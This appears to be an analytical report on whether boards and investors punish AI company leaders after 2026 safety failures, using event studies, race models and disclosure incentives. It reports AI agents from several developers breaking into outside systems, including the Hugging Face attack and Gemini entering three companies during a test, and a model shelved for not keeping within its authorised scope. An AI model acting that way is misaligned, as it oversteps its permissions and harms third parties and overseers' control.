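Nobody announced that Vogt had been forced out, but Parrino's procedure would probably class his departure as forced, because he was 38 and left abruptly with no new job. The case combines most of the conditions that make removal likely. General Motors owned about 80% of Cruise, so its founder couldn't outvote it. The regulator had stopped Cruise from operating, and Cruise was already losing General Motors hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. It is therefore hard to say whether Vogt would have left if the accident had caused the same injury but cost General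 Motors nothing.

Users of the social network X found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature in January 2026. Musk controlled xAI, so unlike in the General Motors case, there was no owner above him who could remove him. Several of xAI's co-founders left within weeks, but this was during a wider reorganisation, and no public evidence links their exits to the images.

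OpenAI's leaders drew plenty of criticism over the agents' break-ins of 2026. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the company's management needed to take responsibility (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). By the start of October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its agents, and official inquiries were under way in Washington and California.

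The consequences so far have affected OpenAI's projects. Greg Brockman said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it describes as a real competitive disadvantage. Altman was still chief executive on 30 November, when he marked ChatGPT's fourth anniversary by calling for limits that keep people in control, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

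Amodei was running Anthropic when it sold shares to the public on 20 November. Zuckerberg, Pichai and Musk were still leading their companies in the autumn. Jensen Huang was the only head of a major AI company known to have lost his post in that period, and his resignation was unrelated to a safety failure.

It may be too early to tell whether the leaders of 2026 will keep their posts. By the start of December, fewer than five months had passed since the Hugging Face attack. Within five months of their companies' failures, Vogt and Smith had left and BP had announced Hayward's departure, but Muilenburg was still in charge of Boeing five months after each of its crashes.

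### Departures below the top at OpenAI

If boards protect leaders by blaming subordinates, as Leone and Liu found with finance chiefs, one would expect the people responsible for containing agents to lose their jobs. Several people who worked on safety left OpenAI in 2026, but the public evidence doesn't show that the company was punishing any of them for the break-ins.

Johannes Heidecke's departure as head of safety came too early to be a response to the Hugging Face attack. *Wired* reported his departure on 10 July. By OpenAI's account, the attack began on 11 July, and the company didn't trace it to its own agents until 20 July. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems and that the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. He said the aim was to give safety work an earlier and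 more direct role in decisions about models. Putting safety under research may not achieve that, but the reorganisation isn't evidence that Heidecke had failed at his job.

OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the end of September. Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that OpenAI allowed to examine its records for six days. Nobody has accused any of the three of causing the failure.

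OpenAI said the three employees it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The company also said each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. In an internal memo that OpenAI released, an unnamed research leader agreed with the three employees' safety recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

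All three dispute this. Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing its intellectual property and calls the dismissal pretextual. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed the access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

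Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a written rule that OpenAI rarely enforced, and the company may have enforced it because it disliked their contacts with outsiders. The written evidence of the violations would help settle the matter, as would a comparison with how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

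California law may not protect the researchers even if their account is right. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the research group LawAI, who explains that the state protects employees who report concerns to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private groups. Bullock withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were fair.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major model, resigned in the autumn because he thought the company wasn't being careful enough. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted by Mint, he blamed a culture that "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wants AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields and to find better ways to make sure models behave safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it was expanding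 its work with outside evaluators and monitoring models earlier in training, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

The Hugging Face attack also contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who left with a public warning about the direction of the technology. So a failure at one developer can lead an employee of a rival to resign while the leaders of both companies keep their posts.

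Executives responsible for the failures left Equifax and Cruise, whereas the known departures at OpenAI were of people whose job was to find or report dangers. Robinson chose to leave and the reasons for the dismissals are disputed, so these departures don't prove that OpenAI was getting rid of its critics. Still, because safety staff can leave without anyone responsible for a failure leaving, their turnover is a bad measure of whether a company has held anyone to account.

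### None out of five

The table names five chief executives who kept their posts: Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Musk. It would be a mistake to conclude that the chance of removal is zero. Suppose that each had the same chance, p, of losing the post after a safety failure, and that the five outcomes were independent. The chance that all five would survive is (1 − p)⁵. This falls to 5% when

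p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

So the true rate could be as high as 45%, since at that rate five leaders in a row would still keep their posts about one time in 20. There are fewer than 29 leading AI developers, but it would take 29 leaders who had all kept their posts to bring this upper bound below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%.

Five cases can do little to distinguish between the rates found in other industries. If AI leaders faced only the ordinary risk of about 3.3% a year, all five would keep their posts for a year 85% of the time. If they faced the 29% risk that Leone and Liu found for founders after misreporting, all five would keep their posts 18% of the time. Even at the 43% that Beneish and colleagues found for chief executives in general, all five would keep them 6% of the time. The record fits a low rate best, but it doesn't rule out the rate for founders.

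Including Vogt gives one removal among six leaders, or 17%. The same kind of calculation gives a 90% confidence interval of about 1% to 58%. But Vogt ran a subsidiary, and a parent company can replace the head of a subsidiary more easily than most boards can replace a founder.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. All four developers whose agents broke into outside systems in 2026 faced the same political climate and investor enthusiasm for AI. A board that saw rival companies keep their leaders had less reason to dismiss its own. If the outcomes are linked, five cases provide less information than five independent ones would.

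Two of the five leaders could hardly have been removed. Zuckerberg can replace his directors, and Musk had nobody above him at xAI when the Grok images appeared. Their cases show the effect of voting control and give almost no evidence about how boards respond to safety failures. Excluding them leaves three leaders who kept their posts and raises the upper bound on the rate of removal to 63%.

Counting incidents instead of leaders would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, but those notifications are not 100 separate tests of Altman's position, because the same directors were deciding about the same person each time, probably for the same reasons.

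### Failures that stay private

The table can include only failures that became public, and companies don't always disclose them. Nolan describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months but disclosed the incident only after independent researchers found out. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards.

If publicity itself puts leaders at risk, as Colak and colleagues found, then a removal rate based only on public failures will overstate how often leaders lose their posts after a failure. Suppose an industry has 20 serious failures and only five become public. One leader loses the post after a public failure, and none do after a hidden one. The removal rate would be 20% for public failures but 5% for all failures.

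The bias could also run the other way. A board that learned of a hidden failure might quietly remove its chief executive and announce a retirement, and the departure would be recorded as voluntary. This seems less likely at the best-known AI developers, whose leaders attract so much attention that people would look for the reason behind an unexplained exit.

The removal rate also depends on which cases are included. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, kept his post. He had held it for only about seven months, so directors had little reason to blame him. Prosecutors charged the test driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Adding this case to the six would lower the removal rate from 17% to 14%, and other self-driving companies could supply more cases in which leaders lost or kept their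 posts.

The list also depends on what developers report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are in the table for 2026 because they disclosed what their agents had done, and a developer that never looked for such incidents would be missing from it.

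## Do investors and markets punish safety failures?

By December 2026, no developer whose agents broke into outside systems had publicly replaced its chief executive. Boards can punish a leader for a failure, and so can investors if they decide it has made the company worth less. But investors may dislike other things more, such as a delayed product or the loss of a leader they admire.

### How investors can reach a leader

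If enough investors lose confidence in a leader and sell their shares, the share price falls. A lower price makes the leader poorer and makes shares less useful for paying researchers. The company must also sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money. The fall gives directors who already doubt the leader a public reason to act, unless a founder controls their seats.

Refusing to buy new shares puts the most pressure on a company that spends more than it earns. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* puts OpenAI's adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the $15 billion it reportedly raised in November would last about four months, though this is a rough estimate because an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent. However, investors who already own shares hurt themselves by refusing,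 and others may buy the new shares instead.

Shareholders can also bring securities class actions, which seek compensation for themselves rather than for the company, as the oversight suits described earlier do. They claim that the company misled them about what they were buying. Alphabet faces such a suit over the timing and development of a Gemini model, according to MarketBeat's *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOG) Stock Price Up 7.1%*. Nvidia faces one for allegedly not telling investors about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. As reported, neither suit is about a system that endangered anyone.

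Large investors can press directors in private, which leaves little evidence. Onmanorama's *Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia chief executive, igniting tech surge* (2026) quotes Steve Sosnick, a strategist at Interactive Brokers, as saying it would be "impossible to know" how far shareholders or the government had intervened to bring Huang back.

| Route | Private shares | Listed shares with few votes | Debt |
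|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Often needs the company's consent | Possible on any trading day | Possible, often at a discount |
| Refusing new money | Strong if the company is losing money | Weak unless the company needs to issue shares | Strong when a loan falls due |
| Voting | Depends on the terms of the investment | A founder or trust can outvote them | None, unless the loan contract grants rights |
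| Suing | For deception or breach of contract | For deception, often as a group | For breach of the loan contract |
| Private pressure | Available to the largest investors | Available to the largest investors | Available to the main lenders |

Lenders have more reason than shareholders to want caution. Suppose releasing a model early would double a company's profits but add five percentage points to its risk of default. A lender who is owed 100 units and would recover half in a default would expect to lose 2.5 units more, and would gain nothing from the higher profits. The lender could ask for a contract that makes the loan due if the company breaks its own safety rules, or demand a say in who runs the company, as MPower's lenders did.

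### Measuring the market's reaction

A share can fall on the day of a safety failure because the whole market is falling. Economists use event studies to separate the two. They first find the day when investors learned the news, which may be months after the failure itself. They then use earlier prices, typically from the previous year, to estimate how strongly the share usually moves with the market. This sensitivity is called beta. The expected return is beta times the market's return that day, plus a small constant that one can usually ignore over a single day. The abnormal return is whatever remains:

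abnormal return = actual return − (beta × market return)

Suppose a share falls 2% on a day when the market falls 1.5%, and its beta is 1.2. The expected return is 1.2 × −1.5% = −1.8%, so the abnormal return is −0.2%. For a company worth $3.4 trillion, that is a loss of $6.8 billion.

Shares also move for reasons unrelated to either the market or the event. If those movements have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, a 0.2% fall is ordinary, even when it amounts to a loss of $6.8 billion. Researchers reduce this noise by averaging over many events, but to detect an average effect of 0.2% they would need about (2 × 1.5 / 0.2)² = 225 independent events. Listed AI developers have had far fewer public safety failures than that, and OpenAI had no listed shares in 2026.

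Studies of cyberattacks have larger samples. Kamiya and colleagues, who also documented the cuts in chief executives' bonuses, found that attacks significantly reduced shareholders' wealth only when the attackers took customers' financial information. If investors treat AI incidents the same way, they will react to a chatbot leaking its users' bank details but hardly at all to an agent breaking into a stranger's computer.

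### Google's disclosure

An incident involving Google's Gemini model gives a rough indication of how investors react to safety failures. Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May 2026, during a test by the security firm Irregular. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* states that Google learned of this in late July but disclosed it only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, were up 0.25% in after-hours trading on Friday, 18 September.

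On Monday, Alphabet's Class C shares rose 1.88%, according to finanzen.at's *Montagshandel in New York* (2026). The Business Times' *US stocks* gives the day's rise in three possible benchmarks. The table below uses MarketBeat's November beta of 1.21 for the S&P 500 and a beta of 1 for the other two, which means Alphabet is assumed to move one for one with them. Alphabet was worth about $4.2 trillion before trading began, assuming its share count hadn't changed since November.

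| Benchmark | Benchmark's rise | Alphabet's expected rise | Abnormal return | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.49% | 1.80% | +0.08% | +$3 billion |
| Nasdaq Composite | 2.26% | 2.26% | −0.38% | −$16 billion |
| S&P communication services sector | 4.16% | 4.16% | −2.28% | −$97 billion |

The sector comparison gives the most dramatic result but is probably the worst of the three, because the sector includes Meta, whose shares rose 11.4% that day after the bank Wells Fargo raised its price target. Alphabet could look weak beside Meta without having lost anything over Gemini. Even a true loss of $97 billion would be hard to detect, because with the same assumed noise of 1.5% a day, Alphabet's value could easily move by $127 billion in either direction without any news.

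Other news about Google came out at the same time. *Alphabet-Aktie steigt* reports that Ireland's data protection regulator had fined the company more than €400 million over its use of location data. The fine itself was about 0.01% of Alphabet's value, so it would hardly change the calculation.

A more important problem is that investors may have expected Google's disclosure, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already admitted to similar incidents. An event study measures only how a stock reacts to unexpected news. If Google's share price had already fallen a little after each rival's disclosure, the September figures would not include those losses.

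Investors might also see good news in an incident. If an agent can guess its way into a protected system, that shows it is capable, and Google said that Gemini had stopped each intrusion once it identified the target as real. An investor could reasonably conclude that Alphabet's product was powerful and the damage small.

In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard getting a fact about a space telescope wrong. The mistake endangered nobody, but investors were worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI.

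The prospect of more caution also seems to have unsettled investors. The Business Times reports that safety warnings from the leaders of AI companies set off a worldwide sell-off of technology shares in mid-September 2026. But American shares recovered much of their early losses on 14 September, according to *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026), and a week later the Nasdaq closed at a record. Investors pointed to signs that spending on AI was still growing, though falling oil prices and bond yields also helped.

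### OpenAI's valuation

OpenAI's reported valuation rose about 47%, from $852 billion in March 2026 to $1.25 trillion in November. Between those months, its agents attacked Hugging Face and the company paused some of its training. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written confirmation of the new figure from OpenAI and notes that the two valuations may not be measured the same way. The March figure includes the $122 billion invested in that round.

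Investors may have cared about the attack even though OpenAI's valuation rose by 47%, because its revenue was growing too. Interfax-Ukraine reports that revenue rose by about 50% between the second and third quarters, to $10 billion. If this growth alone would have raised the valuation by 60%, to about $1.36 trillion, the incidents could have cost OpenAI about $113 billion in valuation and still left a 47% rise. Measuring their effect would require knowing what investors would have paid without them.

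OpenAI first sought to raise at least $30 billion in this round at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then reduced its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) attributes the reduction to growing concern about whether the industry can sustain its infrastructure spending, and doesn't mention the break-ins. The reports give no evidence that safety was among the reasons, though it could have been, since stricter regulation would make that spending harder to recover.

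Nervous investors in a private company can also ask for protection instead of a lower price. They might demand to be repaid before other shareholders if the company fails, or to receive extra shares if a later funding round values the company lower. The headline valuation would stay the same, and outsiders rarely see these terms, so they could miss a change in investors' view of a developer's risk.

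### Anthropic's first days on the market

Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins months before it sold shares to the public. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and nearly all of the $81.3 billion went to the company itself, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. Seven business partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

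Investors ordered about six times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer, according to an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, quoted in The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. PitchBook estimated their value at $79.

Anthropic's shares soon fell below their IPO price of $83. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, reports that they closed at $81.91 on 24 November, after falling as low as $75.61. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) says the reason for that day's fall wasn't immediately clear. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* cites worries about high valuations and the cost of data centres, and lists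 competition from cheaper models and sales by insiders among the risks ahead. It doesn't mention the break-ins. Facebook's shares fell below their offer price on their second trading day in 2012, so an early fall is a poor guide to how a company will do.

Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold about 3.37 million shares to the banks running the offering, for more than $280 million. That was only about 1.4% of a founder's holding, and founders sell shares for many reasons, so the sales aren't evidence that either of them expects a disaster.

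None of this can show what the break-ins cost Anthropic. Its shares weren't trading when it disclosed the break-ins, so we can't compare prices before and after. Heavy demand for the shares doesn't show the cost either, because the company and its banks set the offer price with demand in mind. If every investor had reduced their own valuation by 10% because of safety concerns, the banks could have lowered the price and still sold every share.

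The sale shows that a developer can disclose that its agents broke into other companies' systems and still raise more money in an initial public offering than any company had before. Other developers may therefore be less afraid to disclose their own incidents, which would be good for safety, but they may also worry less about having incidents.

### What Nvidia lost and regained

Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in the week of Huang's exit, including after-hours trading that Wednesday, according to a Reuters figure that International Business Times cites. The shares fell by more than 8% again that Thursday, after the company announced his resignation.

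Nvidia faced a shareholder lawsuit and the prospect of tighter export controls at the same time as the scandal and the loss of its leader. An event study can't divide a single day's fall in share price between causes that investors heard about on the same day.

If investors had mainly objected to Huang's conduct, his resignation should have reassured them. The further fall after he resigned weakly suggests that many were more worried about Nvidia losing him, although a sudden exit could also have made them suspect that worse news was coming.

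The market's reaction to Huang's return supports the same conclusion. Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% on 23 November, adding nearly $1 trillion to its value, according to Nairametrics' *Nvidia market value jumps nearly $1 trillion as Huang returns as CEO* (2026). The S&P 500 rose 4.75% that day. If Nvidia's beta were 2, its expected rise would have been 9.5%, leaving an abnormal return of about 21.5%, or roughly $650 billion.

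That estimate is probably too low, because Nvidia is so large that its own shares help move the index. If Nvidia made up 6% of the S&P 500, its rise would have lifted the index by nearly two percentage points, and the other companies' shares would have risen by only about 3% on average. Measured against that 3%, Nvidia's abnormal return would be about 25%, or $750 billion. Some of the other companies probably also rose because Huang was returning, so this figure may still leave out part of the effect.

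However, some of the rise may have had little to do with Huang. Nvidia's shares had fallen 13.7% the previous Friday, during a wider sell-off in technology shares and after Reuters reported that regulators were investigating the company's accounting. Investors may have decided they had overreacted. Nairametrics notes that much of the market's recovery began before Nvidia announced the reinstatement. But President Trump had publicly called for Huang's return the night before, so some traders may have been betting on it.

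According to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Rockets 33% After Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, analysts valued Huang so highly because they thought his personal relationships with suppliers helped Nvidia secure scarce manufacturing capacity on good terms. Sosnick described him as "too big to be fired".

A board considering whether to dismiss an AI developer's leader after a safety failure will probably remember these figures. In Taylor's model, the direct cost of replacing a typical chief executive is about $300 million. Investors seem to have valued Huang's return at more than a thousand times that, whereas the effect of Alphabet's break-ins was indistinguishable from an ordinary day's trading. Directors who look mainly at the share price would therefore have much more to fear from removing a celebrated leader than from keeping one whose agents had broken into other companies. They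 might also overestimate the danger of removing their own leader, since few leaders matter as much to investors as Huang does.

### What the pauses cost OpenAI

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, in addition to the pause in September, which it describes as a competitive disadvantage. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

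OpenAI's third-quarter results don't show any loss of customers. Revenue rose sharply, and the number of people paying for ChatGPT grew to about 100 million, according to Interfax-Ukraine. But the third quarter is too early to judge the effect of a pause in training, which mostly affects models the company would have sold later. Any sales from GPT-6.1 Astra would have come in the fourth quarter or after.

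OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion between the second and third quarters. Idle computers might account for some of the increase, since a developer usually has to pay for capacity it has reserved even if it goes unused. But the cost of serving more customers could account for all of it.

Suppose that a new model would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 10%, and that shelving it delays that increase by three months. With revenue of $10 billion a quarter, the company would lose $1 billion, or less than a tenth of one percent of its reported valuation. The loss could be many times larger if customers move to a rival during the delay and never return. A developer might therefore accept a short pause on its own but ask for an industry-wide agreement before accepting a long one.

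Some analysts treat slower progress as a threat to a developer's value. Fiona Cincotta of the brokerage StoneX told The Straits Times that slower construction of data centres could affect how fast Anthropic develops, and so its future revenue and valuation. She was talking about a shortage of computing power, not a safety pause, but a long pause would also delay new models.

### Investors with stakes in several developers

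An investor who owns part of several developers might want more caution than an investor who owns only one. Suppose one of three developers can release a model early and gain 8 units of sales, 6 of them taken from the other two. The early release adds 3 units to its own expected accident costs and 4 units to its rivals', since an accident would bring stricter rules and less trust for everyone. The developer gains 8 − 3 = 5 units, so an investor who owns only that company would prefer the early release. But the three companies together lose 6 + 3 + 4 − 8 = 5 units, so an investor who owns the same fraction of each would prefer to wait.

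Some investors hold stakes in several AI companies. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank were the main investors in OpenAI's March round, according to The Rio Times, and Amazon also has a large stake in Anthropic. Funds that track share indexes own Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, and The Straits Times expects index buying to support Anthropic's shares soon. Events at one company can also affect others. On the day Huang returned to Nvidia, shares in the memory-chip maker Micron rose 19%, even though Micron had announced nothing comparable.

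The argument is weaker for investors who also supply the developers. Nvidia sells them chips, and Amazon rents them computing power. Such an investor would still prefer speed if a delay cost it more in lost orders than it saved on its stakes in developers. Index funds own shares in the suppliers too. The mid-September sell-off suggests that a general slowdown would hurt a broad portfolio of technology shares, at least at first.

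Large investors may also be unable to enforce caution even if they want it. Founders can outvote index funds at Meta and Alphabet, and Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry almost no votes. An index fund can't threaten to sell a company's shares while that company remains in the index. The fund's managers can still speak to directors and publicly oppose them at annual meetings, but Meta resisted such pressure over children's safety for years.

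Competition law creates another difficulty, because regulators might see an agreement to restrict supply if the same shareholder persuaded three rivals to delay their models together. Economists have long disagreed over whether American airlines with the same large shareholders compete less and charge higher fares. An investor could reduce the legal risk by asking each developer separately to admit outside testers and report incidents promptly, without proposing a common timetable for releases.

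## Would a greater risk of removal make AI developers safer?

Neither boards nor investors seem to have punished leaders for the break-ins of 2026, so people who want safer AI might want boards or regulators to dismiss leaders more readily. A leader who fears dismissal could respond by preventing failures or by hiding them, and may fear falling behind a rival more than causing an accident.

### A choice between speed and care

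Suppose a leader can release a model now or test it for a few more months. Speed brings the leader a private gain, g, which may be money, prestige or satisfaction. It also raises the chance of a serious incident by 0.10. An incident becomes known with probability 0.8 and then costs the leader the post with probability 0.5. If the post is worth 100 units to the leader, the expected loss from speed is

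0.10 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 4

The leader chooses care only if g is below 4. (All figures in this example are invented.) If the board always dismissed the leader after a known incident, the threshold would rise to 8. If every incident became known but the board was no stricter, the threshold would rise only to 5. For a founder who controls the board, the threshold is close to zero.

The threat of removal encourages care only if removal depends on safety. Suppose the post is worth 10 units a year, and the leader has a 10% chance each year of losing it for unrelated reasons. The leader can then expect to keep it for about ten years, so it is worth 100 units. If boards became less patient about everything and the yearly chance rose to 25%, the leader could expect only four more years, worth 40 units. The threshold for care would fall from 4 to 1.6, because a leader who will probably leave soon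 anyway has less to lose.

### When a rival may win first

Being careful can also lead to a leader's dismissal. Suppose the extra testing raises the chance that a rival wins the market by 0.2, and the board would then dismiss the leader with probability 0.3. The leader's expected loss from the extra testing is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 units, compared with 4 from releasing the model early, so the leader would release early even if g were zero. Doubling both probabilities of dismissal would raise the expected losses to 12 and 8 units, which widens the gap between them.

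The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster ones. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last choice, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants weren't running companies, but the result suggests that a leader may take more risks after losing ground.

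*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known model of such a race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing. Teams differ in their enmity, which is how much they would mind a rival's victory. With an enmity of 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster.

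According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), when the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up is then indifferent between losing and overtaking, because losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and overtaking would mean cutting its own safety to 0.2, which is also worth 0.2. If the leading team raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up would overtake, because it would get 0.4 by overtaking and only 0.3 by losing.

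The model does not include boards, but a board that dismisses leaders for coming second in effect raises their enmity. If enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the winner's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.25. Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gave half to causes the teams liked much better than a rival's victory (an enmity of 0.2), its safety would rise to 0.72. They suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs.

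Economists disagree about whether a larger danger would slow the race between AI developers. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. If a catastrophe would hurt both developers equally, a developer whose rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway faces the same risk whether or not it deploys one itself, so its choice depends only on the prize for being first. Tan also expects that accidents short of an existential disaster won't slow the race, because they leave the prize intact.

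A penalty that falls only on the developer who deploys still affects the decision to deploy, and dismissal is one such penalty. But Tan calculates that private liability would have to be twice each player's loss from a catastrophe, and no job is worth that much. A board also can't dismiss anyone after a catastrophe that destroys the company and everything else. The threat of dismissal has to work before then, by applying to smaller accidents that people survive.

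*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is more optimistic. In its model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and it ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading firm pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either. The two papers differ mainly because Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and the rival will continue regardless, whereas Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms keep earning and can respond to each other's restraint.

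Secrecy makes such restraint harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can temporarily hide its latest capabilities can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Yet *Racing to the precipice* finds that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. In that model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so information only shows them how close the race is, and they cannot reward a rival's caution.

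If a greater risk of removal made only one chief executive more cautious, it would probably achieve little while the others kept racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers in the period when AI systems begin to speed up AI research. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. When only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a scenario, so the results illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. Gan attributes about 65% of the extra risk from racing to the contest for the prize, and the rest to each developer ignoring the danger it creates for the others. With a starting risk of 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%.

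### Does job security make leaders more careful or less?

Managers who are likely to lose their posts take fewer business risks. *Termination risk and managerial risk taking* found that a 10% increase in its measure of the risk of dismissal went with a 5% to 23% fall in the volatility of the typical company's share returns. Connelly, Li and colleagues (2020), in *CEO dismissal*, found that when a large American company dismissed its chief executive, the heads of competing companies took fewer strategic risks, apparently because they feared for their own posts. An experiment with senior executives supported that explanation. So the first dismissal over an AI safety failure might make leaders at several companies more careful.

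Connelly and colleagues left out dismissals for misconduct because they thought other chief executives would not see themselves in those cases. By the same reasoning, AI leaders who consider themselves honest might worry little if a rival were dismissed for lying about an escaped agent, but they might all worry if the dismissal were over weak test environments.

None of these studies measured safety, and less business risk may not mean less danger. *CEO Job Security and Risk-Taking* also found that companies took fewer risks when their chief executives were more likely to lose their posts, largely because the companies invested less. An insecure leader of an AI developer might cut research into controlling AI systems, which costs money now and may pay off only years later. Copying rivals may also be the safest choice for the leader's own career. If they all release models quickly, a leader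 who does the same would be hard to single out after an accident.

A long pause for testing is an investment with an early cost and a late return, so a leader with a secure job may find it easier to order one. *CEO Turnover and Volatility under Long-Term Employment Contracts* (Cziraki and Groen-Xu, 2019) examined 3,954 fixed-term contracts. Under the same chief executive, a company took more risk when more of the contract remained. Cziraki and Groen-Xu think this reflects long-term projects with an uncertain course. As a contract neared its end, dismissal became more likely and depended more on performance. Chief executives without a fixed term invested much less throughout their time in office than those with one, according to a study of 3,717 contracts described by strategy+business, a management magazine. But job security could equally let a leader start a reckless project.

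A board can protect a leader from dismissal for some reasons and not others. In the example with a rival, the leader expected to lose 6 units by being careful and 4 by being fast. If the board credibly promised never to dismiss the leader for losing ground during a safety pause, the expected loss from being careful would fall to zero, and the leader would again choose care whenever g was below 4. The promise would be hard to enforce, because a board that wants to dismiss a slow leader can usually give another reason.

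### Whether to disclose

A leader often learns of an incident before the board or the public does. Suppose a leader who discloses it has a 30% chance of being removed. If the leader hides it, there is a 40% chance that someone finds out, and then a 60% chance of removal. The overall chance of removal after hiding it is 24% (0.4 × 0.6), so the leader is less likely to be removed by keeping quiet.

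Raising both removal probabilities by half leaves that choice unchanged, because the risk is still higher after disclosing (0.45) than after hiding (0.36). It may even lead some honest leaders to hide incidents, because the benefit of hiding rises from 0.06 × 100 = 6 units to 9. A leader who valued honesty at 8 units would have disclosed the incident before the increase, but wouldn't afterwards.

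The table combines this choice with the earlier one between speed and care. A leader who can hide incidents has less to fear from causing them, so the threshold for care starts lower, at 0.10 × 0.24 × 100 = 2.4.

| Policy | Risk of removal if the leader discloses | Risk if the leader hides it | Safer choice | Leader chooses care if g is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.24 | Hide | 2.4 |
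| Both removal probabilities rise by half | 0.45 | 0.36 | Hide | 3.6 |
| Chance of discovery rises to 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Disclose | 3.0 |
| Removal after disclosure falls to 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | Disclose | 2.0 |
| Discovery rises to 0.6 and both removal probabilities rise by half | 0.45 | 0.54 | Disclose | 4.5 |

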